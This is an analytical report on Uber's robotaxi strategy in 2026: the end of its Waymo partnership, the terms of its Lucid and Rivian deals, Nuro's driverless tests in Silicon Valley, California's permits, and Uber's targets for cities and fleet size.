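Waymo's expansion fits that account. After the Atlanta launch it announced no new cities with Uber, and by July 2026 it had opened its own app in six cities besides San Francisco and Los Angeles, according to Transport Topics' *Waymo explores options to leave Uber robotaxi deal*. Popa's (2026) *Waymo and Uber quietly part ways in Phoenix* reports that the companies' arrangement there ended in June after three years. Waymo had been selling rides in Phoenix both directly and through Uber, as Uber predicts companies across the industry will, so the ending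 is some evidence against that prediction. But it isn't clear which company wanted to stop, and Uber was already preparing to work with another partner in the city.

A month later, the Financial Times reported that Waymo had discussed internally whether to end its remaining agreements with Uber. *Waymo weighs ending Uber robotaxi partnership* (Vimal, 2026) summarised the causes as growing tension over operations in Austin and Atlanta and over AV regulation. Uber had repeatedly complained about safety and reliability, according to *Waymo to end Uber exclusivity in Austin and Atlanta* (Popa, 2026).

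In public Khosrowshahi was much warmer. On the August call he described Waymo as "a terrific product" and said the partnership on the ground remained very strong. But he also told analysts that "sometimes you got to slow down" to get regulation that lasts, and mentioned the real problems AVs had had near school buses and emergency vehicles. A slower pace would also give Uber's other partners time to catch up with Waymo.

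Uber confirmed on 24 July that Waymo had given notice. Waymo plans to open its own app in Austin and Atlanta in January 2028, which will end the exclusivity in both cities. Its current cars will stay on Uber until at least May 2028, when the contract runs out. Uber's shares fell more than 4% that day.

Some headlines since then have exaggerated by reporting that Waymo is cutting ties with Uber. Uber plans to keep listing Waymo's cars for as long as the agreement lasts, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Plans Direct App Bookings in Austin, Atlanta Starting January 2028* (2026), so riders should be able to book them through either app for at least four months.

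The exclusivity has also restricted Uber. Uber said that once it ended, the company would be able to bring other AV developers into Austin and Atlanta, and would be ready to do so. Until then, Waymo is Uber's only AV supplier in those two cities, where the companies work most closely together, even though Uber is spending billions of dollars to avoid depending on a single supplier.

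## Which companies is Uber backing, and on what terms?

Uber's largest deals are with two American electric-car makers, Lucid and Rivian. It is buying shares in both companies and has agreed that it or its fleet partners will buy their cars. *Uber will operate its own robotaxis again* (Mathews, 2026) points out that in earlier partnerships, Uber only connected other companies' cars to its app.

| | Lucid | Rivian |
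|---|---|---|
| What it supplies | The car; Nuro supplies the driving system | The car and the driving system |
| Uber's investment | $500 million | $300 million at first, then up to $950 million |
| Cars promised | At least 35,000 | 10,000, with an option on up to 40,000 more |
| Who buys them | Uber and fleet operators it chooses | Uber or its fleet partners |
| Main conditions | Quality, volume and on-time delivery | Proof by set dates that the driving system works |
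| Restrictions | Uber needs Lucid's consent to sell its newest shares before late 2027 | Rivian can't sell driverless cars to Uber's direct competitors for a set period |
| First city | San Francisco Bay Area, early 2027 | San Francisco and Miami, 2028 |

The Lucid launch date comes from *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests in Four Bay Area Cities* (2026), an automated news summary from AiSeek. The companies had previously planned to start in 2026, according to the summary.

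Most of the other partners supply driving technology. On its August call, Uber gave launch plans for several of them.

| Partner | What it supplies | Plans with Uber |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve | Driving software | London and Tokyo by the end of 2026 |
| Waabi | Driving software | 25,000 robotaxis, once it has a deal with a carmaker |
| Baidu | Robotaxis | London by the end of 2026 |
| Pony.ai | Driving system | Zagreb by the end of 2026, with the Croatian company Verne |
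| WeRide | Robotaxis | Among the partners whose own fleets Uber had connected by March 2026 |
| Nvidia | Driving technology for carmakers, including Stellantis | Los Angeles and San Francisco in 2027, and 28 cities by 2028 |

Waabi, which the Financial Times describes as a developer of self-driving trucks, is the least proven of these as a robotaxi company.

Two more commitments have become public since August. In one of them, Uber committed $50 million in November to robotaxi services in Dubai, with driverless rides planned in Jumeirah, Downtown Dubai and the city's financial district by 2027, according to The National's *Uber commits $50m to expand autonomous vehicle services across Dubai by 2027* (2026). At $75,000 a car, the whole sum would buy fewer than 700 vehicles.

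The other is a $100 million investment in Atoms, a company founded by Travis Kalanick, Uber's former chief executive. Atoms employs Anthony Levandowski, the engineer at the centre of Waymo's lawsuit against Uber, who was later convicted and pardoned. *Uber put $100m into Kalanick's Atoms, which hired Levandowski* (Popa, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that Levandowski is developing robotaxi technology there and that Atoms has held early talks with Uber about using it. Atoms says it has "no plans to enter the saturated robotaxi market", but adds that Uber may use its technology for rides. It is therefore uncertain whether the $100 million is a robotaxi investment.

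### How the Rivian milestones work

Uber and Rivian signed their contracts on 18 March 2026. According to Rivian's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), a filing with the American securities regulator, Uber agreed to buy $300 million of Rivian shares once regulators had approved the deal. It will buy up to $950 million more if Rivian meets four further milestones, some of which require "proven autonomy quality". The filing doesn't specify the tests or the amount attached to each milestone.

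Uber got a fixed price only for the first shares, based on Rivian's average share price over the 30 trading days before the deal. For each later purchase, it will pay the average over the 30 trading days before Rivian meets the milestone. The milestones protect Uber from putting more money into a failing project, but if the project goes well, Uber may have to pay more per share. At an average of $20, for example, Uber's $237.5 million would buy about 11.9 million shares. If good test results had already pushed the average to $40, the same money would buy half as many.

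Separate agreements cover the cars. Uber or its fleet partners are expected to buy 10,000 robotaxis based on Rivian's R2, which is smaller and cheaper than Rivian's earlier cars, and can buy up to 40,000 more in 2030, according to *Uber is betting $1.25 billion on Rivian to build a fleet* (Chapman, 2026). After San Francisco and Miami, the companies hope to reach 25 cities in the United States, Canada and Europe by 2031.

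As well as paying for the cars, Uber will pay licence fees for Rivian's driving software. A "most favored nation" clause, which normally prevents the seller from offering another customer a better price, covers pricing for a set number of vehicles. But the two companies still have to agree on prices for the "next phase" of their relationship, and have up to a year after a particular milestone to do so. If that phase includes the additional 40,000 cars, Uber has an option to buy them without yet knowing what they will cost.

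In return for its money and orders, Uber gets some protection from competitors. The first 10,000 cars will be available only on Uber's app, according to Bloomberg Government's *Uber to Invest Up to $1.25 Billion in Rivian in Robotaxi Bet* (2026). For an agreed period, Rivian also can't sell any car with its driverless system to Uber's direct competitors. Uber gets a further head start in each new city where the companies launch. Rivian could presumably still sell self-driving cars to private buyers, since the restriction is on sales to Uber's competitors.

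### What happens if Rivian misses a milestone?

If Rivian missed that milestone, Uber would not have to make the share purchase tied to it. Uber would still own the shares it had already bought, which would probably lose value on the news. Mathews reports that the order for 10,000 cars also depends on Rivian meeting development and validation milestones, so Uber shouldn't have to buy robotaxis that can't drive themselves. Uber would mainly lose time, because it would have no Rivians for San Francisco and Miami in 2028 and would have to find other cars or rely on drivers for longer.

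Rivian would keep the $300 million but lose money it may have counted on for development. On the day it announced the deal, it dropped its forecast of positive adjusted EBITDA (profit before interest, tax, depreciation and some other items) in 2027 because it would be spending more on self-driving research. In March, Rivian was still developing the R2's driving system, which is to use 11 cameras, five radars and a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance). It and its suppliers also still had to buy the tools to manufacture the robotaxi. If the technology arrived late, Rivian might have production equipment but no orders, while the exclusivity terms still kept it from selling to Uber's competitors.

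The filing mentions no fine for missing a milestone. Its examples of grounds for ending the agreements don't include a missed milestone either, though it doesn't present the list as complete. Either company can end the main ten-year partnership if the other commits a serious breach and fails to fix it within 90 days, becomes insolvent, or is acquired by a direct competitor. A delay could therefore leave the partnership in place with less money going to Rivian, and the companies might negotiate new dates.

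Uber has also guaranteed to buy a minimum number of cars during set periods, so it can't simply wait for a cheaper robotaxi once Rivian has met its own obligations. The filing doesn't state what Uber would pay if it bought fewer than the minimum.

### How the Lucid deal grew

In July 2025 Uber announced that it would invest $300 million in Lucid and order 20,000 of its Gravity SUVs to use as robotaxis. The investment closed that September. On 14 April 2026 Uber agreed to invest another $200 million and raised the order to at least 35,000 cars. Electrek (2026) calculated from a later share filing that Uber owned 11.5% of Lucid.

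The new order was for 25,000 of Lucid's planned Midsize cars. It brought the total to 35,000 rather than 45,000 because, according to Lucid's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), some of the Midsize cars count towards the earlier commitment. That implies a minimum of 10,000 Gravitys, half the original number. More than 70% of the combined order is now for a model that Lucid hasn't started to produce.

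Lucid aims to begin making the robotaxi version of the Midsize in late 2028. Uber and its fleet operators would then have six years to buy the 25,000 cars, so some may not arrive until 2034. Lucid plans to spend Uber's latest $200 million on designing and developing this version, which Uber has also promised to buy.

The guaranteed volume that Khosrowshahi described in August has conditions. Lucid must deliver the robotaxis on time, meet quality and volume requirements, and keep making the ordinary Midsize. For sales outside the United States, it must also obtain the necessary permits. If private buyers don't want the Midsize and Lucid stops making it, Uber's obligation to buy the robotaxi version could also end.

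### Can Lucid deliver the cars?

Lucid estimated an operating loss of about $1 billion on revenue of about $282 million in the first quarter of 2026. It built 5,500 cars that quarter but delivered only 3,093, so its stock of unsold cars grew.

The company has since cut jobs and production. In June it announced about 1,500 layoffs, or 18% of its staff, after dismissing 12% of its workforce in February, according to Ars Technica's *Lucid lays off 1,500 workers in second big cut of the year* (2026). It also ended one of the two shifts at its Arizona factory. In August Khosrowshahi praised the new chief executive, Silvio Napoli, for taking "bold steps" to cut costs and focus on the quality of the cars.

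*Lucid Production Plunges As The EV Maker Tries To Clear Inventory* (Dnistran, 2026) reports that Lucid built 2,954 cars in the third quarter and delivered 3,806, which reduced its inventory. Production was 38% lower than in the second quarter, and the total for the first nine months was about 13,200. In April, Lucid had still expected to build at least 25,000 cars in the year.

There are some signs that the cuts are working. Lucid used 30% less cash in the third quarter than in the second (Lucid, 2026). Revenue was $350 million, slightly more than a year earlier but 12% below analysts' expectations (24/7 Wall St., 2026). When Lucid explained its disappointing results in November, however, its CEO said the company hadn't known where its own cars were (Dent, 2026). That is worrying because Lucid's biggest robotaxi order depends on punctual delivery.

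Lucid now depends on Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund, whose affiliate is its majority shareholder. In April 2026 the fund agreed to buy $550 million of new Lucid shares and increased a loan facility by $500 million. In November Lucid announced another $1.75 billion increase in the facility. The fund made an additional $2.8 billion available that year, 14 times what Uber invested.

With the latest increase, Lucid had $3.75 billion of liquidity, meaning cash plus money it can still borrow. Much of that will become debt if Lucid uses it. Lucid (2026) disclosed that by late August the company had borrowed $1.7 billion from the Saudi facility and could borrow about $800 million more. If it borrowed nothing more before the November increase, about $2.55 billion of the $3.75 billion was unused Saudi credit. Lucid's liabilities also exceeded its assets by $2.1 billion.

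Lucid expects its liquidity to last into the final quarter of 2027, which implies spending of roughly $250 million to $310 million a month. At that rate, Uber's $500 million investment would cover about two months. Lucid plans to launch the ordinary Midsize in the second half of 2027, shortly before the money is expected to run out. The robotaxi version isn't due until about a year later, so Lucid will probably need new funding before it can build most of Uber's order. It will also have to repay or refinance the Saudi loan. As of April, that loan was due in August 2029, less than a year after the planned start of robotaxi production.

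Khosrowshahi told analysts that PIF's support, Napoli's changes and the work with Nuro were the right combination for Lucid to meet its commitments. PIF is a big investor in Uber and has a representative on Uber's board. That gives the fund another reason to keep Lucid going, but it also means Khosrowshahi was vouching for a company owned by one of Uber's major shareholders.

Factory capacity is a smaller problem, because 25,000 cars over six years is about 4,200 a year, fewer than Lucid built in the first quarter of 2026. But at $75,000 each, those cars would bring in only about $310 million a year, less than Lucid's revenue in the third quarter. Uber's order can help Lucid but is too small to rescue it, so Lucid has to sell many more cars to the public or persuade PIF to keep paying for its losses.

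Uber looks more likely to get its Gravity robotaxis than its Midsize ones, because Lucid already makes the Gravity. If Lucid ran out of money, Uber would lose much of its planned supply of robotaxis and most of its investment in Lucid. It has already lost much of that investment on paper. Lucid's shares traded at $3.46 on 4 November, compared with the $8.32 Uber paid in April. At $3.46, the shares Uber bought for $500 million would be worth about $131 million.

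### Adding up the stakes

Uber's investments in Lucid and Rivian total $800 million, or $1.75 billion if Rivian meets its later milestones. The Financial Times estimated Uber's investments across all its partners at more than $2.5 billion.

The newspaper probably counted the full $1.25 billion for Rivian, including the conditional money. Uber's stakes in Wayve, Waabi and the remaining partners would then need to total about $750 million. If the newspaper counted only the first $300 million for Rivian, those stakes would have to total at least $1.7 billion, more than three times Uber's investment in Lucid, which seems less plausible.

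The Atoms investment would raise the total for the three companies to $1.85 billion. It may not belong in the comparison, though, because it became public five months after the newspaper's estimate and Atoms denies that it is entering the robotaxi business.

### Did Uber's money attract the other investors?

Uber says developers of driving software raise $2.50 from other investors for each dollar it invests in them. Krishnamurthy said Uber's role as an anchor investor "helps catalyze" their fundraising. It probably does, because a developer promised access to Uber's riders is less likely to build a robotaxi that nobody uses, and other investors may take Uber's decision to invest as a sign that the technology is good.

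The ratio can't show how often that happened, because Uber tends to choose companies that other investors also like. If a promising developer was about to raise $250 million anyway and Uber added $100 million, the ratio would be $2.50 for each of Uber's dollars, even though Uber had attracted none of the other money. Krishnamurthy also didn't explain which funding rounds he had counted, or whether the other investors had agreed to invest before Uber did.

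Lucid's April funding produces a similar ratio, although Lucid is a carmaker and may not be in Uber's calculation. PIF put in $550 million and Uber $200 million, or $2.75 for each dollar from Uber. The two deals came on the same day, and Uber's larger order may have encouraged PIF to invest. But PIF already controlled Lucid and had agreed in August 2024 to lend it $750 million, almost a year before Uber announced its first investment. PIF would very likely have put more money into Lucid in 2026 even without Uber.

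Better evidence would be investors who made their funding conditional on a deal with Uber, or a comparison with similar developers that Uber didn't back. Uber gave neither kind of evidence on the August call.

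## How does the Lucid and Nuro robotaxi work, and how far have the San Francisco tests got?

As of early December 2026, the public can't yet ride in the robotaxi that Lucid, Nuro and Uber are developing for the San Francisco Bay Area. On 24 November the companies announced that they had begun testing it on public roads with no safety operator aboard. *Uber Begins Driverless Robotaxi Tests In Bay Area* (Maxwell, 2026) lists the test cities as Palo Alto, Mountain View, Los Altos and Sunnyvale, which are in Silicon Valley, roughly 30 to 40 miles south of San Francisco. Employees are due to start driverless rides in the coming months, and the companies plan to open the service to the public in the first quarter of 2027.

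### Lucid's car

The robotaxi is a version of Lucid's electric SUV, the Gravity, with room for up to six passengers. The ordinary Gravity can travel up to 450 miles on a charge and regain 200 miles in as little as 11 minutes, according to Kothari in *Lucid Gravity Robotaxis Just Took A Major Step Toward Commercial Launch*. That should leave more of the day for paid trips, though Lucid hasn't disclosed how much range the robotaxi loses to its extra weight. The ordinary Gravity starts at $81,750 without self-driving equipment, slightly more than the $70,000 to $80,000 that Khosrowshahi mentioned in August.

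Nuro's software requests a rate of deceleration rather than a brake pressure, and the car divides the braking between its electric motors, which recover energy as they slow the wheels, and its hydraulic brakes. If the car is travelling at 25 mph, or about 37 feet per second, and the software requests that it slow by 8 feet per second every second, it should stop in under five seconds, after about 84 feet. When the car is going downhill with six people aboard, Lucid's system has to brake harder to slow it at the same rate, but Nuro's software doesn't have to calculate how much harder.

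A robotaxi also needs backups for failures that a human driver might handle by pushing harder on the pedal. Lucid's *Robotaxi Readiness* (2026) describes duplicate steering sensors and brakes that keep working if a component fails. It mentions simulations, closed-course driving and extreme-temperature tests, but gives no results.

### Nuro's driving system

Nuro's system uses cameras, radars and lidars to see all around the car. A camera can read a traffic light but judges distance less well than a lidar, which can't see colour. Radar measures speed directly and copes better with fog than the other two. Some of the sensors sit in the bodywork and the rest in a low module on the roof. An Nvidia computer processes their readings. According to Nuro, Lucid will install the equipment on its production line in Arizona, which should be cheaper than refitting finished cars.

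Driving software has to perceive what is around the car, predict what will happen next and plan a response. Before a right turn, for example, it has to recognise that a shape near the kerb is a person, estimate whether she will step out, and decide whether to go or wait. It repeats this many times a second, so it can change its plan if she walks away. A mistake in perception can cause mistakes in the later steps. In 2018, an Uber test car failed to predict Elaine Herzberg's path because it had not recognised her as a pedestrian.

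Khosrowshahi says Nuro is adopting end-to-end models. These may handle unusual situations better than hand-written rules, but they may not have separate programs for perception, prediction and planning that engineers can check one at a time.

### Who is responsible for what?

Nuro handles most of the testing. Nuro's *First Responder Interaction Plan* (2026), written for police and firefighters in Texas, lists the company as the owner of the cars. When a Gravity runs without a safety operator, a Nuro employee monitors it remotely. Nuro also answers emergency calls about its cars, sends someone to the scene of a crash and tows the vehicle away.

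The arrangement will change when the public service opens. Uber has licensed Nuro's driving system. Uber and its fleet partners will own and operate the cars, so they should be responsible for cleaning and charging them. Uber also runs the booking app and designs what riders see in the cabin, and it will probably handle ordinary complaints and lost property. Nuro is the obvious choice to keep providing remote help, because its staff know the software.

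Responsibility for a crash could be harder to assign. If a car stopped too late, investigators would need to know whether Nuro's software had commanded too little braking or Lucid's brakes had failed to deliver the amount commanded. A record of the commands and the braking delivered would help them find out.

### A ride from request to drop-off

A rider will request the car in Uber's app and look for their initials on its roof display. The car has to stop close enough for the rider to find it, without blocking a driveway or a lane. The Next Web's *Uber and Nuro begin employee testing of a Lucid Gravity robotaxi* describes pickups and drop-offs as among the hardest parts of autonomous ride-hailing.

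Inside, the rider can use a screen to adjust the seat heating, climate and music. The screen also shows what the car has detected and where it plans to go. If the Gravity stops at a crosswalk, the screen displays "Waiting for pedestrians". GeekRadar's *Uber’s Lucid robotaxi starts testing with the driver’s seat empty* (2026) points out that a passenger in the back may not be able to see the person crossing in front, and there is no driver to ask. The rider can also contact support or tell the car to pull over.

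According to Nuro's Texas plan, the Gravity keeps to surface streets with speed limits of 45 mph or less when it has no safety operator. The California permit sets the same maximum speed. A driverless trip from Palo Alto to San Francisco's airport would therefore have to avoid the freeway, so Uber might do better to send a human driver.

If the car develops a serious fault, or runs into snow, ice, heavy rain or heavy fog, it turns on its hazard lights and stops. Engineers call this a "minimal risk condition". The plan doesn't specify that the car will leave the traffic lane before it stops. In bad weather, it waits until conditions improve or a remote operator takes control.

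The car also stops when it detects a police car's lights and siren. It switches off its motors and locks its brakes, and it won't drive itself again until an officer has told Nuro's remote staff that it can go. The staff may be able to steer it out of the way if the officer asks. After a crash, the car won't drive itself, so the passenger will need another ride.

### How far the tests have got

Lucid delivered the first test cars to Nuro in September 2025. People were still driving them manually in October, according to Bloomberg's *Uber to Take on Waymo in San Francisco With Lucid Robotaxis* (2025). Nuro (2026) says autonomous testing on public roads began in December 2025.

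| Date | Stage | In the driver's seat |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Road testing under manual control | A driver |
| December 2025 | Autonomous testing on public roads | Safety operator |
| April 2026 | Rides for selected Uber employees in the Bay Area | Safety operator |
| November 2026 | Driverless testing in four Silicon Valley cities | Nobody |
| Coming months | Driverless rides for employees | Nobody |
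| First quarter of 2027 | Planned public launch | Nobody |

The employees who began riding in April booked through the Uber app, so the companies could test the whole service, including pickups. Nuro had a permit for driverless testing by early May but didn't announce such tests on public roads until late November, which suggests it was waiting for its technology to be ready, not for regulatory approval. Nuro first ran the cars without operators on a closed course in Las Vegas, according to *Uber, Nuro and Lucid Pull the Safety Driver* (Faisal, 2026). The exercises included encounters with pedestrians and with other road users who failed to give way.

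In January the companies expected to carry customers before the end of 2026, and in August Khosrowshahi still listed the Bay Area among the launches due by then. If they meet the new date of the end of March, the delay will be a few months at most. But that is only about four months after the announcement of driverless testing, and the employee rides have to take place in that time.

Kothari reports that the driverless tests involve more than 100 Gravitys, with better hardware and software than the cars in the previous phase. These cars aren't necessarily all on the road and empty at the same time. Nuro's cars in Houston, for example, still have safety operators. The companies also need vehicles built for commercial service, and The Next Web reported in April that Lucid would start producing them in late 2026.

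### California's two regulators

Nuro holds the permits for the current San Francisco tests. In December 2016, Maxwell writes, Travis Kalanick put Uber's self-driving cars on the city's streets without the permits California required, and about a week later the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) ordered them off the road.

The DMV decides whether a car may drive itself on public roads. It issues separate permits for testing with a safety operator, testing without one, and deployment, which means use outside a test programme. The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) decides whether a company may carry passengers in the car and whether it may charge them. A company can offer free rides under a CPUC pilot permit but needs a CPUC deployment permit to charge fares. Both permits come in a "drivered" version, with a safety operator, and a driverless one.

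| Permit | Regulator | What it allows | Does Nuro have it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing with a safety operator | DMV | Testing on any public road in California | Yes |
| Driverless testing | DMV | Testing with nobody at the wheel | Yes, for the Gravity in Santa Clara and San Mateo counties, at up to 45 mph |
| Deployment | DMV | Use outside a test programme | Yes, in the same counties at 25 to 35 mph, but the DMV's list names no vehicle |
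| Drivered pilot | CPUC | Free rides with a safety operator | Yes, since May 2026 |
| Driverless pilot | CPUC | Free rides without one | No sign of it |
| Drivered deployment | CPUC | Paid rides with a safety operator | No sign of it |
| Driverless deployment | CPUC | Paid rides without one | No sign of it |

Neither Uber nor Lucid appears on the lists that the California DMV published in October and November, and the commission's permit for the project names only Nuro. Auto Connected Car News (2026) reported in May that Nuro's known permits allow neither fares nor driverless passenger service, so none of them would let the companies start the paid, driverless service they have planned.

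It is less clear whether Nuro needs another permit for the driverless employee rides. Uber's employees were already riding with safety operators in April, before the commission issued Nuro's passenger permit on 7 May. That suggests the commission's rules may apply differently to rides for a company's own staff.

To offer paid rides, Nuro probably first has to change its DMV deployment permit. It already had permission for driverless deliveries with a small vehicle called the R3, according to Engadget's *Nuro approved to test its driverless Uber robotaxis on California roads* (2026). The existing deployment permit may therefore cover the R3 but not the Gravity. The top speed of 35 mph would also rule out some of the roads where Nuro is now testing. Neither of Nuro's driverless DMV permits covers the city of San Francisco, where Waymo already operates.

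The companies also need a driverless deployment permit from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC). According to the commission's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, applicants must hold a DMV deployment permit and submit a plan for protecting passengers. They apply through a formal request called an advice letter, which commission staff often suspend for further review.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Class P Charter-Party Permit* (2026) shows that Nuro got its drivered pilot permit four weeks after applying. A permit to charge fares in driverless cars will probably take longer, because passengers have no operator to turn to in an emergency. If the companies don't have it by March, they could delay the launch, or apply to start with free rides or with safety operators. They might call either of these a launch, but their plan is for paid rides without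 an operator.

### Miles, disengagements and collisions

California has for years required companies to report their test miles and disengagements, which are the times when a person takes over from the driving system or the system hands back control. The annual reports have traditionally covered the 12 months to the end of November. Nuro began testing the Gravity autonomously in December 2025, so its first full year of figures would not normally appear until early 2027. No official annual totals exist yet for the Gravity's miles, disengagements or collisions, and press reports of the November announcement include none from the companies.

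The disengagement figures may never appear in that form, because the California DMV planned to replace them under new rules in 2026. Its proposed measures include traffic violations recorded by the police and failures of the driving system. These make more sense for driverless cars, which have nobody aboard to take over. Even under the older rules, a company doesn't have to report disengagements from a service running under a deployment permit.

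Disengagements are also a poor way to compare developers. Suppose one company's cars drive 10,000 miles downtown with 10 disengagements, and another's drive 10,000 miles through quiet suburbs with two. The second company's software may be better, or its roads may be easier. Its operators may also wait longer before taking over, which would lower its count but make the tests more dangerous. A single company's rate is more useful when it tests the same software on the same roads over time.

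California's reports cover only public roads in the state, according to Movemnt. They would therefore leave out Nuro's work in Houston, on the Las Vegas course and in simulation, including any problems or useful experience from that work.

Collision reports arrive sooner. California's earlier rules, described in Paso Robles Daily News' *DMV authorizes WeRide to test driverless vehicles in San Jose*, required companies to report within 10 days any collision involving a driverless test car. The state has since revised those rules. A report doesn't establish fault, since a robotaxi hit from behind at a red light still counts as a collision.

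The fleet is also too small to reveal much about rare accidents. If 100 Gravitys each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 3.65 million miles in a year. A year without a serious crash would show, with 95% confidence, only that such crashes happened less often than about once every 1.2 million miles. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for each road death, so the fleet would need about 65 years without a death to show that it was at least as safe as American drivers by that measure. Minor collisions are much more common, so they could reveal a problem within months.

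## How many robotaxis run on Uber, and how far is that from its targets?

Uber expects to have about 700 fully autonomous vehicles on its app at the end of 2026. Its partners have committed 120,000, about 170 times as many. Uber is much closer to its targets for cities than to its targets for vehicles, partly because a city counts as soon as a few robotaxis are operating there.

### Where riders can get a robotaxi

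In August 2026, Uber said autonomous vehicles were available on its app in seven cities, but it didn't name the cities in its written remarks. Its earlier announcements point to at least six.

| City | Partner at launch | Opened on Uber | Safety operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi | WeRide | December 2024 | Aboard at first; driverless rides began in late 2025 |
| Austin | Waymo | March 2025 | None |
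| Atlanta | Waymo | June 2025 | None |
| Riyadh | WeRide | October 2025 | Aboard at launch |
| Dallas | Avride | December 2025 | Aboard at launch |
| Dubai | WeRide | December 2025 | Aboard at launch |

The seventh city may be Arlington, Texas, which Uber listed among its next markets in November 2025, according to TipRanks. Phoenix would have been the eighth, but Waymo's cars there left Uber's app in June 2026.

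Some of the cars in Riyadh, Dallas and Dubai may have stopped carrying human operators since those services opened. Uber's $50 million expansion in Dubai runs to 2027, so large parts of the city probably don't have driverless rides yet.

Uber's forecast of 700 cars isn't broken down by city. Waymo may supply a large part of the total, since the two companies planned a fleet of "hundreds" for Austin and Atlanta. If Waymo had 300 cars in those two cities, Uber's other partners would have 400 between them. Uber could lose Waymo's cars as early as May 2028, when its contract with Waymo runs out, and would then need hundreds of new cars to keep its total from falling.

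### Cities Uber has announced

Uber and its partners have named many more cities than they have opened. These are the main plans for late 2026 and early 2027.

| City | Partner | Planned start |
|---|---|---|
| London | Wayve | Within weeks of 5 August 2026 |
| London | Baidu | By the end of 2026 |
| Tokyo | Wayve and Nissan | Pilot in the second half of 2026 |
| Zagreb | Pony.ai and Verne | By the end of 2026 |
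| Las Vegas | Zoox | By the end of 2026 |
| Los Angeles | Volkswagen | 2026 |
| Hong Kong, Houston, Madrid, Zurich | Various | 2026 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | Lucid and Nuro | First quarter of 2027 |
| Munich | Autobrains | Early 2027 |

The Munich service would begin with a safety operator. Igal Raichelgauz, chief executive of the AV developer Autobrains, announced the possible date in August, according to the German news report *Bericht* (2026).

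In August, Uber said it was "on track for as many as 15" live cities by the end of the year. In April, S&P Global had described the target as at least 15, about half of them in the United States. The table lists nine cities with planned starts in 2026. If none of these was among the seven already live in August, Uber has to open eight of the nine to reach 15. The Bay Area launch has slipped into 2027, so it won't count toward the target.

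Uber could still get close to its target for cities, because a launch can involve only a few cars, with someone still in the driver's seat. Reports on its November results give a new forecast for the number of cars but no new count of cities, so seven cities is the last firm figure. In early December, Uber had less than four weeks left to meet the target.

Uber's next target, set with Nvidia, is at least 28 cities by 2028. Going from seven cities in August 2026 to 28 at the end of 2028 would take a launch roughly every six weeks. From the Abu Dhabi opening to August 2026, the number of live cities grew by one about every three months, so Uber would have to double its pace. That looks feasible, since AiSeek reports that more than a dozen robotaxi makers have signed up. However, many of the new services could be very small. With 700 cars in 15 cities, for example, Uber would average 47 cars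 per city.

### When does Uber expect 2,000 cars?

Reports differ on when Uber expects to pass 2,000 cars, the next step in Khosrowshahi's November forecast. ABC Bourse gives the date in French as "d'ici 2027", which can mean before 2027 begins. That reading can't be right, because the fleet would have to grow from 700 to 2,000 cars on the last day of 2026.

Trader-Zeitung's *Kommerzielle Skalierung*, a German report published the same day, gives the end of 2027 as the date for the 2,000 vehicles. Insider Monkey's *Uber Expects More Than 2,000 Driverless Vehicles in 2027* gives only the year in its headline. The calculations below use the end of 2027, which is the safest reading.

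"Fully autonomous" presumably excludes cars with a safety operator aboard. If so, a city that opens with operators counts towards the 15 cities, but its cars don't count towards the 700, so Uber could meet either target and miss the other.

### What share of Uber's trips is that?

If each car completed 25 trips a day, near the bottom of the range Khosrowshahi gave in August, 700 cars would provide 122,500 trips a week. That is 0.04% of the roughly 312 million trips Uber handles each week.

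| Robotaxis | Trips a week at 25 a day | Share of Uber's current trips |
|---|---|---|
| 700 | 122,500 | 0.04% |
| 2,000 | 350,000 | 0.11% |
| 120,000 | 21 million | 6.7% |

Uber's total includes deliveries, so robotaxis' share of rides would be higher. But total trips rose 16% in the year to the third quarter, secwatch.observer reported, and if that growth continued for five more years, Uber would handle about 655 million trips a week. The full 120,000 robotaxis would then provide about 3% of them. Their share of gross bookings could be larger, because many of the cars are meant for American cities and the average ride costs much more in the US than elsewhere.

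### How fast would the fleet have to grow?

Uber and its partners would have to multiply their fleet by 60 to go from 2,000 cars to 120,000. That means nearly quadrupling it every year for three years, or multiplying it by about 2.8 every year for four.

| End of year | Target reached in three years | Target reached in four years |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2028 | 7,800 | 5,600 |
| 2029 | 30,700 | 15,500 |
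| 2030 | 120,000 | 43,100 |
| 2031 | | 120,000 |

The four-year rate is almost the same as the one Uber has forecast for 2027, when it expects to go from 700 cars to 2,000. It is also close to the growth rate of Waymo, the market leader, which had about 700 cars around the start of 2025 and roughly 4,000 in November 2026. Waymo's fleet therefore multiplied by about 2.5 each year. Uber could conceivably grow a little faster than that for a year or two because it has several suppliers.

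The last year would be more difficult than it looks in percentage terms, because on the four-year path the partners would have to add about 77,000 robotaxis in 2031 alone. Lucid, which has the largest known order, built about 13,200 cars of all kinds in the first nine months of 2026.

The known contracts also run more slowly than either path. Lucid's Midsize order, for example, could run until 2034. Some of the 120,000 robotaxis will therefore probably arrive after 2031, even if every partner delivers on time. Uber wouldn't be missing a deadline, because it set no date for the full number.

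Uber also aims to carry more AV trips than any other company in the world by 2029. Whether it can depends mostly on how many trips its rivals carry. If Waymo reached a million trips a week and stopped growing, Uber could match it with about 5,700 cars, each making 25 trips a day. But if Waymo doubled its current 500,000 trips a week every year, which is slower than its fleet has been growing, it would carry four million a week in late 2029. Uber would then need about 23,000 cars, which it would have on the table's three-year path but fall well short of on the four-year path. Chinese operators such as Baidu could carry even more trips than Waymo, although any Baidu trips booked through Uber would presumably count towards Uber's total too.

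### What sets the pace?

Over the next year, the main limit on the number of robotaxis on Uber is probably how quickly its partners can get their systems ready to run without operators. Building the 1,300 cars to be added in 2027 is a small job for a car factory, but the partners will need longer to get permission to run them that way and to become confident enough to do it.

If the Lucid robotaxi opens to the public on schedule, it will do so about a year and a half after the first test cars, including almost a year of trials with safety operators. In Abu Dhabi, WeRide also took about a year to go from its first Uber passengers to driverless rides. Waymo and Uber moved much faster in Austin, opening their service six months after announcing it, but Waymo was already running driverless cars in other cities.

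Uber was more confident about this stage a year ago. At a conference held by the bank UBS in late 2025, its management called AV technology "solved" and said the next phase was to scale it commercially, according to the summary in Platform Aeronaut's *Uber (UBER)*. That was a fair description of Waymo's position in several cities but too optimistic about Uber's other partners, many of which still had safety operators in their vehicles.

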